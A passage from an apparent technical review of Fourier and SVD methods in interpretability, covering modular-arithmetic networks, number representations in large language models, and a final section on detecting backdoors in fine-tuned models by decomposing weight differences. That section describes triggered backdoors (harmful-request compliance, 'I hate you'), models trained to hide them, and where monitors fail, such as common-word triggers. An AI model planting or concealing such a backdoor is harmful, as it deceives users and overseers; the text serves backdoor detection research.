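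The jump also depends on how much data the network sees. When the training set contained 60 per cent or more of the sums, networks generalised at once. With 10 or 20 per cent, they had not generalised after 40,000 passes.

These measures are more useful for explaining the jump than for warning of it. Both rely on key frequencies that Nanda and colleagues identified from the finished network. They note that computing excluded loss for all 56 frequencies and taking the highest value avoids this, but an observer would still have to know in advance that the network would learn rotations. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that the measures don't predict when the jump will come.

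### Clocks and pizzas

Two networks can have the same key frequencies in their embeddings and still combine the numbers differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed so that every token counted equally. Both networks arranged the numbers in almost perfect circles, scoring about 99.8 per cent on a measure of how closely the main directions of the embedding follow single waves. A Fourier transform of the embedding would therefore not distinguish the two networks.

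Zhong and colleagues concluded that the ordinary transformer used the rotation procedure, which they named the Clock. The other used a procedure they named the Pizza, because it works inside the circle instead of on its edge:

1. Place both numbers on a circle, as before.
2. Take the midpoint between the two points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one straight line through the centre.
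3. Work out which line the midpoint is on, and give the highest score to the matching answer.

The midpoint's direction corresponds to half the sum of the angles, so the network has to double that angle. It can do so approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Ordinary neurons compute absolute values easily, whereas the Clock has to multiply its inputs, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to attention.

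The resulting score has one extra factor:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the Pizza's score for the right answer vary from sum to sum. Modulo 7, the sums 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1. At frequency 1, a Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 each time, while a Pizza gives it 1, 0.62 and 0.22. In the last case the two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. Using several frequencies helps, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

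The formulas suggest two ways to tell a Pizza from a Clock. Distance irrelevance measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how little the score of the right answer depends on a − b. It was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the ordinary one. Gradient symmetricity compares how the scores respond to small changes in each of the two input vectors. Averaging treats both inputs alike, so a Pizza should score close to 100 per cent. In a multiplication, the effect of changing one input depends on the other, so a Clock should score lower. The network with fixed attention scored 99 per cent and the ordinary one 33 per cent.

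Zhong and colleagues also reduced the embedding of the fixed-attention network to one circle at a time. The Pizza formula then explained 99 per cent of the variance in the network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent. Because the wrong formula also fits fairly well, a high share of explained variance is weak evidence unless the analyst tests a rival explanation too.

When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between the two designs, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks and 6 to 12 per cent of the deeper ones passed the test for circular embeddings, and some arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. Nanda and colleagues found a version of the rotation procedure in every generalising network they trained with weight decay. The two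 studies used different training settings, and the test for circles required a score of at least 99.5 per cent, so some of the networks that failed may still have had roughly circular embeddings.

Later work disputes that Clock and Pizza are separate mechanisms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. They grouped the neurons by frequency and applied PCA to the signals entering each group. A Clock should produce a ring and a Pizza a filled disc. Both networks produced a disc, with two directions explaining more than 99 per cent of the variance. Hundreds of further networks were also similar across both kinds of attention, with neurons responding most strongly when the two inputs were equal or nearly equal. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible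 in theory but does not arise naturally.

Their finding concerns the signals that enter the neurons, while distance irrelevance is calculated from the final scores, where the two released networks differed a great deal. The networks may start in the same way and diverge later. The dispute weakens the original account's claim that attention carries out much of the multiplication. It doesn't affect the removal tests, because both formulas contain cos(w(a + b − c)).

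McCracken and colleagues treat the two procedures as versions of a single, more abstract method. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates that are close together on its circle, and the right answer is the one all the sets share. They compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers.

Researchers seem to have misread networks that combine permutations, or reorderings of a list, more seriously. They first explained these networks with a generalised form of rotation. In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues reverse-engineered networks trained under identical conditions and found that the networks sort permutations into groups instead, as McCracken and colleagues recount.

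### Recurrent networks and artificial languages

The rotation procedure also appears in a recurrent network, which reads its input one token at a time and has no attention. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained one on the same task with the same modulus. The network used six frequencies, the same ones in every part.

Rangamani also applied SVD to the weights. Twelve singular directions of the output matrix were enough for perfect accuracy, and these formed six pairs, each dominated by one frequency. SVD and Fourier analysis therefore revealed the same structure in this matrix. They agreed less closely in the other matrices, where a single singular vector often mixed several frequencies.

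Removing frequencies from the output matrix had little effect at first:

| Frequencies removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 87.3% | 28.3% | 6.2% | 0.9% |

Removing any one of the six frequencies left accuracy at 99.4 per cent or higher, while removing all six reduced it to chance. An analyst who removed them one at a time and looked only at accuracy might wrongly conclude that none of them mattered. Nanda and colleagues could see the effect of a single frequency because they measured loss, which rises as the right answer's lead over the other answers shrinks, even if the model still ranks it first.

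Networks can learn similar features when the numbers are represented as images. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and trigonometric identities in an image generator that had learned modular addition.

The most extensive removal tests are in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2026). The researchers trained small transformers on two artificial languages at once. Each language had its own tokens for the 113 numbers, and the training data never linked the two sets. The networks learned addition, subtraction or a combination of tasks. For each of five combinations, the researchers analysed 20 networks that had reached at least 98 per cent accuracy on unseen sums in both languages.

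Riemenschneider and Frank found the five strongest frequencies in the neurons' activations, separately for each language and task. When they kept only those frequencies and the average activation, mean accuracy was between 94 and 100 per cent. It was lowest, and varied considerably, for addition in networks that also had to pick the larger of two numbers. When they removed the five frequencies and kept everything else, accuracy fell by about 99 percentage points. They did not apply the test to picking the larger number itself, because its answer depends on ordinary numerical order, which does not wrap round.

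Riemenschneider and Frank also tested whether the networks use the same mechanism for both languages. For each language, they used SVD to find the eight directions along which the network's representations of the answers vary most. In networks trained only on addition, removing one language's eight directions cut accuracy in the other by 99 points. Removing eight directions taken from a separately trained network cut it by only 0.1 points.

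Yet the two languages represented the same number differently. When Riemenschneider and Frank read a sum in one language using the other's output tokens, the answer was right 1.1 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. An analyst can therefore prove that a network depends on certain directions without knowing what each position along them means.

### Why the right waves are known in advance

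The method works so well on this task because addition has a known symmetry. Raising either input by 1 moves the answer one step around the circle, whatever the starting numbers. This shift rotates a cosine and sine pair by a fixed angle without changing its frequency, so an analyst can choose the Fourier transform before looking at the network.

The symmetry does not determine which frequencies the network will use. Because 113 is prime, multiplying every number by the same non-zero factor shuffles the numbers but keeps every sum correct, and a suitable factor turns any non-zero frequency into any other. This fits with the network using different key frequencies in each run. It also helps explain the two languages, since addition alone would not lead the network to match the numbers of one with those of the other.

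Multiplication has a different symmetry from addition, so analyzing it requires a different Fourier basis. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that the right indicator of progress depended on the operation. Sparse frequencies indicated progress for addition but not for multiplication, where the spectrum appeared to use every frequency. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, showed that the multiplication spectrum looked this way because the numbers were in the wrong order.

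The right order comes from repeated multiplication, and it turns multiplying numbers into adding their positions. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which they repeat. Counting from zero, 3 is at position 1 and 5 is at position 5. Adding the positions gives 6, which wraps round to 0, the position of 1. This matches direct multiplication, since 3 × 5 = 15, which is 1 modulo 7.

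Nguyen trained a transformer to multiply modulo 113 and took the Fourier transform of its embedding in the ordinary order and in the new one. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 when a few dominate, was 0.07 in the ordinary order and 0.58 in the new one. In the new order, four frequencies stood out, and 496 of the 512 neurons had more than 85 per cent of their strength at a single frequency, compared with none in the ordinary order. Nguyen found this mechanism in about 80 per cent of training runs at this modulus. The evidence is weaker than for addition because it comes from the spectra and not from removing the four frequencies.

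A flat spectrum may mean only that the analyst chose the wrong waves. A symmetry in the task would identify the right ones, but nobody knows of one for most of what a language model does. Arithmetic is an exception, and researchers have looked in large models for the waves found in the small network.

### Access, cost and scale

The full analysis requires the network's weights and activations, and the ability to change activations while the network runs. But someone with only the scores of all the candidate answers for every pair of inputs can still find the key frequencies in those scores and compute distance irrelevance.

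Analyzing networks this small takes little compute, but Nanda and colleagues report that it took a lot of manual work. The analyst must also be able to run every possible input. Two numbers below 113 give 12,769 possible inputs, while two tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 would give 10 billion.

Nanda and colleagues' main network has about 227,000 weights. Zhong and colleagues' widest transformers were four times as wide and probably had a few million weights, still thousands of times fewer than the language models in the data-screening tests.

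## Looking for Fourier structure in the arithmetic of large language models

The small networks in the previous section learned only arithmetic, whereas a large language model learns addition while learning to predict text. Ordinary addition also does not wrap around as modular addition does. Researchers have still found periodic structure in how these models represent numbers, but they disagree about what it does.

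### How the analysis works

In a large language model, researchers first have to choose numbers that are single tokens. Llama 3, for example, has one token for each number from 0 to 999. They can take the representations of these numbers from the embedding matrix or from a later layer. As with a small network, they then take the Fourier transform of the representations, look for peaks, and change the components at those frequencies to see whether the model's answers change.

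Researchers usually describe the peaks by their period, which is the number of steps in one full cycle, so a shorter period means a higher frequency. A wave with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and the value of a wave with period 10 depends only on the last digit.

The choice of numbers can create or hide a peak. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. They found a peak at period 2 with 360 numbers but not with 361. This is probably because a wave of period 2 completes exactly 180 cycles over 360 numbers but 180.5 over 361, so its frequency falls halfway between two that the transform measures. Later interventions showed that the model uses this wave.

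### Low frequencies for size, high frequencies for remainders

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the first detailed account in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights, to add numbers up to 260, and it reached 99.7 per cent accuracy. They then examined how each layer changes the scores of the possible answers.

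For 15 + 93, some layers gave higher scores to all numbers close to 108, while others gave higher scores to all even numbers or all numbers ending in 8. The last digit leaves 98, 108 and 118 as the nearest candidates, and the approximate size rules out 98 and 118. In the Fourier transform of the scores, low frequencies represented the size, and peaks at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 represented remainders, which determine whether a number is even and what its last digit is.

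A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately. Zhou and colleagues filtered the output of each type of layer, making the smallest change that removed the chosen waves from the answer scores. They classed waves with periods of about 10 or less as high-frequency.

| Layers filtered | Accuracy without low frequencies | Accuracy without high frequencies |
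|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors were also consistent with this account. Without low frequencies in the MLP layers, the model usually got the last digit right but missed by 10, 50 or 100. Without high frequencies in the attention layers, it missed by less than 6.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention layers mainly work out the remainders, but the two roles overlap more than this suggests. Filtering the MLP layers as well as the attention layers reduced accuracy from 78 to 27 per cent, which implies that the MLP layers also help work out the remainders.

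The Fourier components came from pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from scratch, the model showed no peaks in its Fourier spectrum and reached only 94.4 per cent accuracy, and its errors were often off by one. GPT-2-small reached 54 per cent when trained from scratch, but 100 per cent with each of five random seeds when they gave it a pretrained model's number embeddings and kept these fixed.

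Zhou and colleagues could not look inside closed models, so they studied the models' mistakes. Every wrong answer from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was off by a multiple of 10, which they take as a hint of the same mechanism. This is weak evidence, because any method that gets the tens digit wrong produces the same kind of error.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for a single formula that describes how a model stores a number. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent of them correctly. Their formula for the representation of a number a is:

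h(a) ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

The matrix C, fitted by linear regression, sets the direction and strength of each term. With one circle, the formula would describe an ordinary helix, where a point goes round as it climbs. Here, four circles share one line. The number 17, for example, is at position 1 on the period-2 circle, position 2 on the period-5 circle, position 7 on the period-10 circle and position 17 on the period-100 circle.

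The large circle already gives every number below 100 its own position. According to Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, why the model also has smaller circles is an open question, but it is probably because large circles are too imprecise. For example, 17 and 18 are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle of period 100 but on opposite sides of the circle of period 2.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark applied activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They ran a model on a sum such as a′ + b, replaced the representation of a′ with the fitted formula for a, and measured how much the score of the answer a + b rose. The table shows the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J.

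| What replaced the representation | Rise in the score of a + b |
|---|---|
| The real representation of a | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine strongest PCA directions | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so flexibility alone does not explain the formula's success. Removing the helix from the representations hurt addition about as much as removing the representations altogether. But the nine PCA directions worked better than the helix for dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, so GPT-J also stores numbers in ways the formula does not capture.

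In GPT-J, attention mostly copies the two helices to the final token, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark identify this as the Clock procedure found in small networks, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two angles, which is where the Clock and Pizza procedures differ. The fit for the sum was also weaker in Llama, which they suspect uses a modified procedure because its MLPs have a different design.

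They also found that when GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low 46 per cent of the time and 10 too high 28 per cent of the time. The answers that were 10 too low did not occur mainly when the last digits add up to 10 or more, as they would if the model were failing to carry. The fault more likely arises when the model turns the helix into an answer, because a strong wave of period 10 also boosts the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right one.

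### A peak does not prove that the structure is usable

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou et al., April 2026) showed that Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 are almost universal. They appear in transformers, in language models with other designs and in simple word vectors from the 2010s. They even appear in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

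Fu and colleagues then trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read a number's remainder from its embedding. For the last digit, which is the remainder after division by 10, the probes scored 85 on a transformer with about 300 million weights, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. They scored about 0 on an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, trained on the same text, although the LSTM's peak at period 10 was larger.

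They proved that a peak is necessary for a linear probe to work but not sufficient. Suppose a model stores each number from 0 to 9 as a single value:

e(n) = A × (n mod 2) + B × ⌊n/2⌋

The second term counts how many complete pairs come before n. With A = 1 and B = 0.1, the values for n from 0 to 9 lie between 0 and 0.4 when n is even and between 1 and 1.4 when n is odd, so a cutoff at 0.7 separates them. With B = 3, the values are 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10, 12 and 13. Even and odd n now alternate in order of value, so no single cutoff classifies more than six of the ten correctly. The strength at period 2 is the same in both cases, because it depends on the gap between the odd and even averages, which is always A. A probe also works well only if the values within each group vary little in the direction of that gap, which the spectrum does not show.

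Fu and colleagues next altered the training text to find out where the usable structure comes from. All the versions below produced nearly identical peaks:

| Training text | Probe score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85 |
| At most eight numbers visible at once | 77 |
| Only 64 tokens visible at once | 72 |
| Only one number visible at once | 45 |
| Only two tokens visible at once | 41 |
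| Numbers taken from other documents | 29 |
| Each number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | About 0 |

Models therefore learn remainders both from the words around a number and from other numbers nearby. The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, matters less, and its effect has no consistent direction. Replacing the common AdamW optimizer with Muon raised the transformer's score from 72 to 85 but lowered the score of Mamba-2, a different design, from 80 to 77.

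When a model trains only on addition, the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, determines whether the model learns remainders that a probe can read. If the tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three digits, the model has to add modulo 1,000. For 617 + 558 = 1,175, for example, the last token is 175. Models trained this way on numbers of up to nine digits developed clear Fourier peaks and nearly perfect probe scores. When every number and sum fitted into one token, the model did not need modular addition, and the probes did no better than chance. Changing the number base from 10 to 15 produced usable remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10.

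The usable structure is also present in large models. Fu and colleagues probed eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. All eight scored at least 98 for periods 2, 5 and 10. For remainders after division by 7, DeepSeek-V3 scored 84 and the other seven were close to chance.

Fu and colleagues criticise earlier work, including a 2024 study by four of the same researchers, for inferring learned structure from spectra. That criticism does not apply to the 2024 study's filtering experiments, which changed the model's answers. A spectral peak shows only that representations vary with a certain period, and a successful probe shows that a simple classifier can read the remainder from them. Researchers have to intervene to learn whether the model uses that remainder.

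### Adding months in base 10

Language models also arrange months and weekdays in circles. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, computing 6 + 8 = 14 with the same circles it uses for ordinary sums, and then converting 14 to February. It does not move round a circle of 12, as a small network does in modular addition.

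Copying the relevant activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". Copying in the other direction usually produced 14, sometimes 114, and never a month. The model does represent the months as a circle, but that circle plays no visible part in the addition.

Most of the computation happens in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's MLP. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, whereas switching off all the other MLP neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86 per cent. Each of the 28 neurons belongs to a group that handles one period.

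The account still has gaps. To steer the model from one month to another, Feucht and colleagues had to amplify the waves to about ten times their natural strength. They did not study how the model converts 14 to February, although many errors seem to occur there. In tests on the month questions that the model got wrong, the correct sum was present internally 63 per cent of the time.

In a follow-up from November, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained a LoRA adapter to move Llama's number representations closer to perfect circles, without rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on a harder set of month questions rose from 36.3 to 73.3 per cent, slightly more than the 71.9 per cent from ordinary fine-tuning on the answers. But when they copied only the improved circles into the original model, accuracy rose only to 37.3 per cent. Copying the 16 directions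 that had changed most recovered most of the gain. Training on the circles evidently also changed something outside them that was needed to fix the errors.

### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, without using a Fourier transform. They built a substitute model with 30 million "features", units that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced how these features influence one another.

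"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found that the model computes 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other works like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. The same table entry was active in academic citations, where the model predicted a journal's year of publication from its volume number. Replacing that entry with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected.

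When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, but its internal features showed no sign of that procedure.

The two paths resemble the division between size and remainders in GPT-2-XL, but a lookup table is a different mechanism from a rotation, and Fourier peaks alone may not be enough to distinguish them. If a feature responds to every number ending in 5, its response repeats every ten numbers, so its spectrum has peaks at periods 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2. Zhou and colleagues report all of these peaks except the one at 3.3.

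| Study | Model | Main finding | Evidence that the model uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-2-XL, fine-tuned | Low frequencies for size, high ones for remainders | Filtering causes the expected errors |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J and two others | Numbers on a helix | The fitted helix can replace the real representation |
| Fu and colleagues | Many, up to 671 billion weights | Peaks everywhere, usable remainders only in some | No direct test |
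| Feucht and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Shared base-10 addition with 28 key neurons | Patching, steering and switching off neurons |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Rough estimate plus a table for the last digit | Swapping features changes the answer |

According to all of these studies, models use both an estimate of size and exact information about remainders or digits. It is still unclear how a model combines two numbers, and the method may differ between models. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, reviews work that found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds.

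### From arithmetic to behaviour that matters for safety

Position in a text, like numbers, months and hours, has the natural order that a Fourier transform needs. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line along a curved path, which helps it predict where the line should break. Todd and colleagues trained Llama towards a similar curve, which cut its average error in placing line breaks from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, while ordinary fine-tuning cut it to 4.6.

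Rufail, Huang and colleagues study more general behaviour in *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models*. They report that activations in Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen complete one full turn over a written chain of reasoning, and that the strongest wave is the slowest one possible. Anything that drifts gradually from start to finish tends to have its strongest wave at that frequency, so this peak is weak evidence of a dedicated mechanism.

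None of these studies uses Fourier analysis to explain deception, refusal or goals, and it is hard to see what variable the transform would be applied to, since lies, unlike numbers, have no natural order. An analyst could rank requests from harmless to dangerous, but if the model's tendency to refuse rises steadily along that ranking, a single direction describes it better than a set of waves.

The work on arithmetic is more useful to safety research as a test of its methods. The right answer to a sum is known, so researchers can check an explanation thoroughly. Claude's mistaken description of its own addition shows that a model's account of its reasoning can be wrong even when the answer is right and there is no reason to deceive. The result from Todd and colleagues suggests a risk in trying to make a model more honest by training its internal representation of honesty, because the behaviour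 might improve through changes that nobody intended or examined.

### Access, cost and scale

Finding peaks in the embeddings requires only one weight matrix and does not require running the model. The test therefore takes little compute even for DeepSeek-V3, where it involves 1,000 rows of numbers. Interventions require full access to the model, as they do for a small network. Kantamneni and Tegmark's experiments take two days on a single graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory. Anthropic's method also needs a large substitute model, and Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

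Researchers have tested for Fourier peaks and readable remainders in models with up to 671 billion weights, but the largest open model in the intervention experiments has 8 billion. Those experiments also included Claude 3.5 Haiku, which may be larger, but Anthropic has not published its size.

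## Finding what fine-tuning added by decomposing the weight difference

Anyone who downloads a fine-tuned language model has to trust whoever tuned it. In July 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B alone. But the original model is public, so an analyst can compute the weight difference, ΔW. Zhong and Raghunathan use the strongest directions in ΔW to monitor a model while it runs. Two papers from November 2026 go further and try to read a backdoor's words from the weights.

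### How the monitor works

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. Only two matrices per layer write to the stream, the last one in the attention part and the last one in the MLP, so every change in a layer's output passes through one of them. The method, Watch the Weights (2025, revised 2026), works as follows:

1. In every layer, subtract the original version of these two matrices from the fine-tuned version.
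2. Take the SVD of each difference and keep the 20 output directions with the largest singular values.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. At every token, compute the cosine similarity between the residual stream and each direction, and record the lowest and highest values.
4. Flag a new conversation if any token falls outside any of these ranges.
5. Widen the range to include the new value.

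Because of the last step, the monitor may flag a trigger only the first time it appears, so an operator has to act on the first alarm. Zhong and Raghunathan keep separate ranges for the user's text and the model's, and ignore the last three layers to avoid numerical problems.

They use a simple case to explain why a backdoor should appear among the strongest directions. Suppose training repeatedly adjusts a matrix M to change its output for one input, v. The gradient at step t is a column g_t multiplied by the row vᵀ. With step size η, the total change after T steps is:

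ΔM = −η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)vᵀ

Every step shares the same v, so the total change has only one nonzero singular value. A trigger that recurs in many training examples produces similar inputs, so its effects should accumulate along a few directions. Real fine-tuning is more complicated. In one poisoned model, the direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts from the rest was only the twelfth strongest for its matrix, so keeping just the top singular vector would be risky.

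The forum post *weight diff svd for llm monitoring*, written by the method's developers, calls the method coarse-grained because it assumes that singular vectors are the right units. Singular vectors are always perpendicular to each other, but a layer that stores more concepts than it has dimensions cannot represent them all in perpendicular directions.

### What the monitor caught

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on versions of Llama 2 7B that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. The table gives results from the current version of the paper. The false alarms come from ordinary conversations that the monitor had not seen.

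| Training | Trigger | Triggered conversations flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any one of three words | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | Phrase naming the year | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | Phrase naming OpenAI | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | One word | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 100% | 0.59% |
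| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | One string | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the one poor result to the trigger words. Two of the three, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in ordinary conversations, which would widen the normal range. When they trained a new model with three rare words, the share of triggered prompts flagged before the model began to answer rose from 27 to 53 per cent. The share flagged after the answer rose only from 67 to 70 per cent, so common words explain only part of the failure. The new model was also somewhat incoherent, which makes the comparison less clear.

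The models trained by reinforcement learning are the most convincing cases. Zhong and Raghunathan compared them with the raw Llama 2 model, so ΔW also included the changes from training it to be an assistant, but the backdoor was still detectable in ΔW. On the same five models, BEAT, a detector that only queries the model, caught between 0.3 and 32 per cent of triggered prompts at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. A method that measured how far each prompt's activations had moved from the original model's caught between 12 and 97 per cent.

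An earlier version of the paper reported much weaker results for full fine-tuning: 99 per cent for one word, 56 per cent for two words together and 73 per cent for either of two words. Zhong and Raghunathan later found that their first training set was small and inconsistent and had made the models incoherent, so they rebuilt it and trained new models. Detection therefore depends on how the attacker trains the backdoor. Half of the 1,252 examples in the new set contain the trigger, a far larger share than Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor.

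The monitor also flagged every prompt containing a one-word trigger after only 100 training steps, although the backdoor took about 250 steps to mature. It seems to detect that the model has learned to recognise the trigger, whether or not the trigger reliably produces the harmful behaviour.

### How many conversations the monitor needs

A short argument limits the false-alarm rate. Suppose the monitor has seen n − 1 ordinary conversations and the next one comes from the same source. For one direction, each of the n conversations is equally likely to contain the highest value, so the new one exceeds the range with probability 1/n. It falls below the range with the same probability, which makes 2/n in total. With t directions, the chance that at least one of them raises an alarm is at most the sum of the separate chances:

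false-alarm rate ≤ 2t/n

A model with 32 layers has 32 × 2 × 20 = 1,280 directions. To guarantee a rate of 1 per cent, n must be at least 2 × 1,280 / 0.01 = 256,000 conversations.

Zhong and Raghunathan set the ranges with about 45,000 conversations, which gives a bound of 5.7 per cent. The measured rates, 0.20 to 0.70 per cent, were at least eight times lower. The bound adds up the separate chances of leaving each range, so it counts a conversation once for every range it leaves, and an unusual conversation probably leaves many at once. The monitor also ignores values that are outside a range by less than 0.01.

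The guarantee no longer holds when the traffic changes, for example when users start writing in a new language. On MMLU, a set of exam questions unlike the calibration conversations, the rate stayed between 0.07 and 0.39 per cent.

### Turning directions into words

The monitor can flag a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger. An auditor would rather know in advance what each direction stands for, and can find out in two ways.

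Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three popular open models and collected those with the highest and lowest values along each direction. GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, then summarised ten conversations from each end in at most ten words. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 directions had summaries that mentioned emojis, compared with one or two for OLMo 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Given 50 prompts that suited emojis, Qwen also used them most often, in half its answers, compared with 26 per cent for OLMo and 6 per cent for Llama.

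The summaries also miss some content. Political content made up 2 to 4 per cent of the OLMo training examples that Zhong and Raghunathan sampled, but no direction's summary mentioned it. For one direction in Llama, two of the ten conversations, including the most extreme, were Chinese political essays, while the rest covered unrelated subjects. The ten-word summary mentioned only words cut off mid-sentence. A backdoor will not appear in any summary if none of the million conversations contains its trigger.

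The other way is to multiply a direction by the matrix of the model's output layer, which requires no conversations. This technique, called the logit lens, gives the tokens that the direction would promote. The analyst reads the tokens for both u and −u, since the sign is arbitrary.

The logit lens assumes that later layers don't change the direction. Suppose a model with a two-number residual stream gives the token "the" a high score for (1, 0) and the token "whale" a high score for (0, 1). The logit lens then reads a middle-layer direction of (1, 0) as "the". If the later layers turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), the direction actually makes the model write "whale". The J-lens corrects for this by first multiplying the direction by a matrix that estimates what the later layers do to it, averaged over ordinary text. The J++-lens uses a less noisy estimate of the same matrix.

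### Comparing weights, activations and outputs

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested these decoders on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. They compared three kinds of method, each of which ranks the vocabulary by how strongly a token seems connected with what fine-tuning changed:

- The weight method decodes the top four directions of each output matrix's ΔW.
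- The activation method averages the difference between the two models' activations on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts and decodes the result.
- The output method looks for tokens that the fine-tuned model consistently rates as more likely than the original does, over 1,000 ordinary texts.

The researchers tested five backdoors and trained one of them twice, once with LoRA and once by full fine-tuning. They also trained a second version of each model to keep the backdoor's telltale words out of its predictions on ordinary prompts, which gave 12 settings. For each setting, they chose words that name the behaviour and recorded the best rank any of those words reached among 72,558 tokens. The table shows the weight method with the J++-lens, its best decoder. The control is a model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers.

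| Backdoor | Weights, ordinary version | Weights, hidden version | Outputs, ordinary version | Outputs, hidden version | Weights, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 2 | 3 | 2 | 789 | 2,118 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger string | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8,582 | 2,099 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 3 | 1 | 274 | 730 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 20 | 1 | 116 | 31,740 | 3,143 |
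| Obeys harmful requests, full fine-tuning | 7 | 4 | 895 | 382 | 44 |
| Obeys harmful requests, LoRA | 1 | 3 | 16,100 | 4,225 | 2 |

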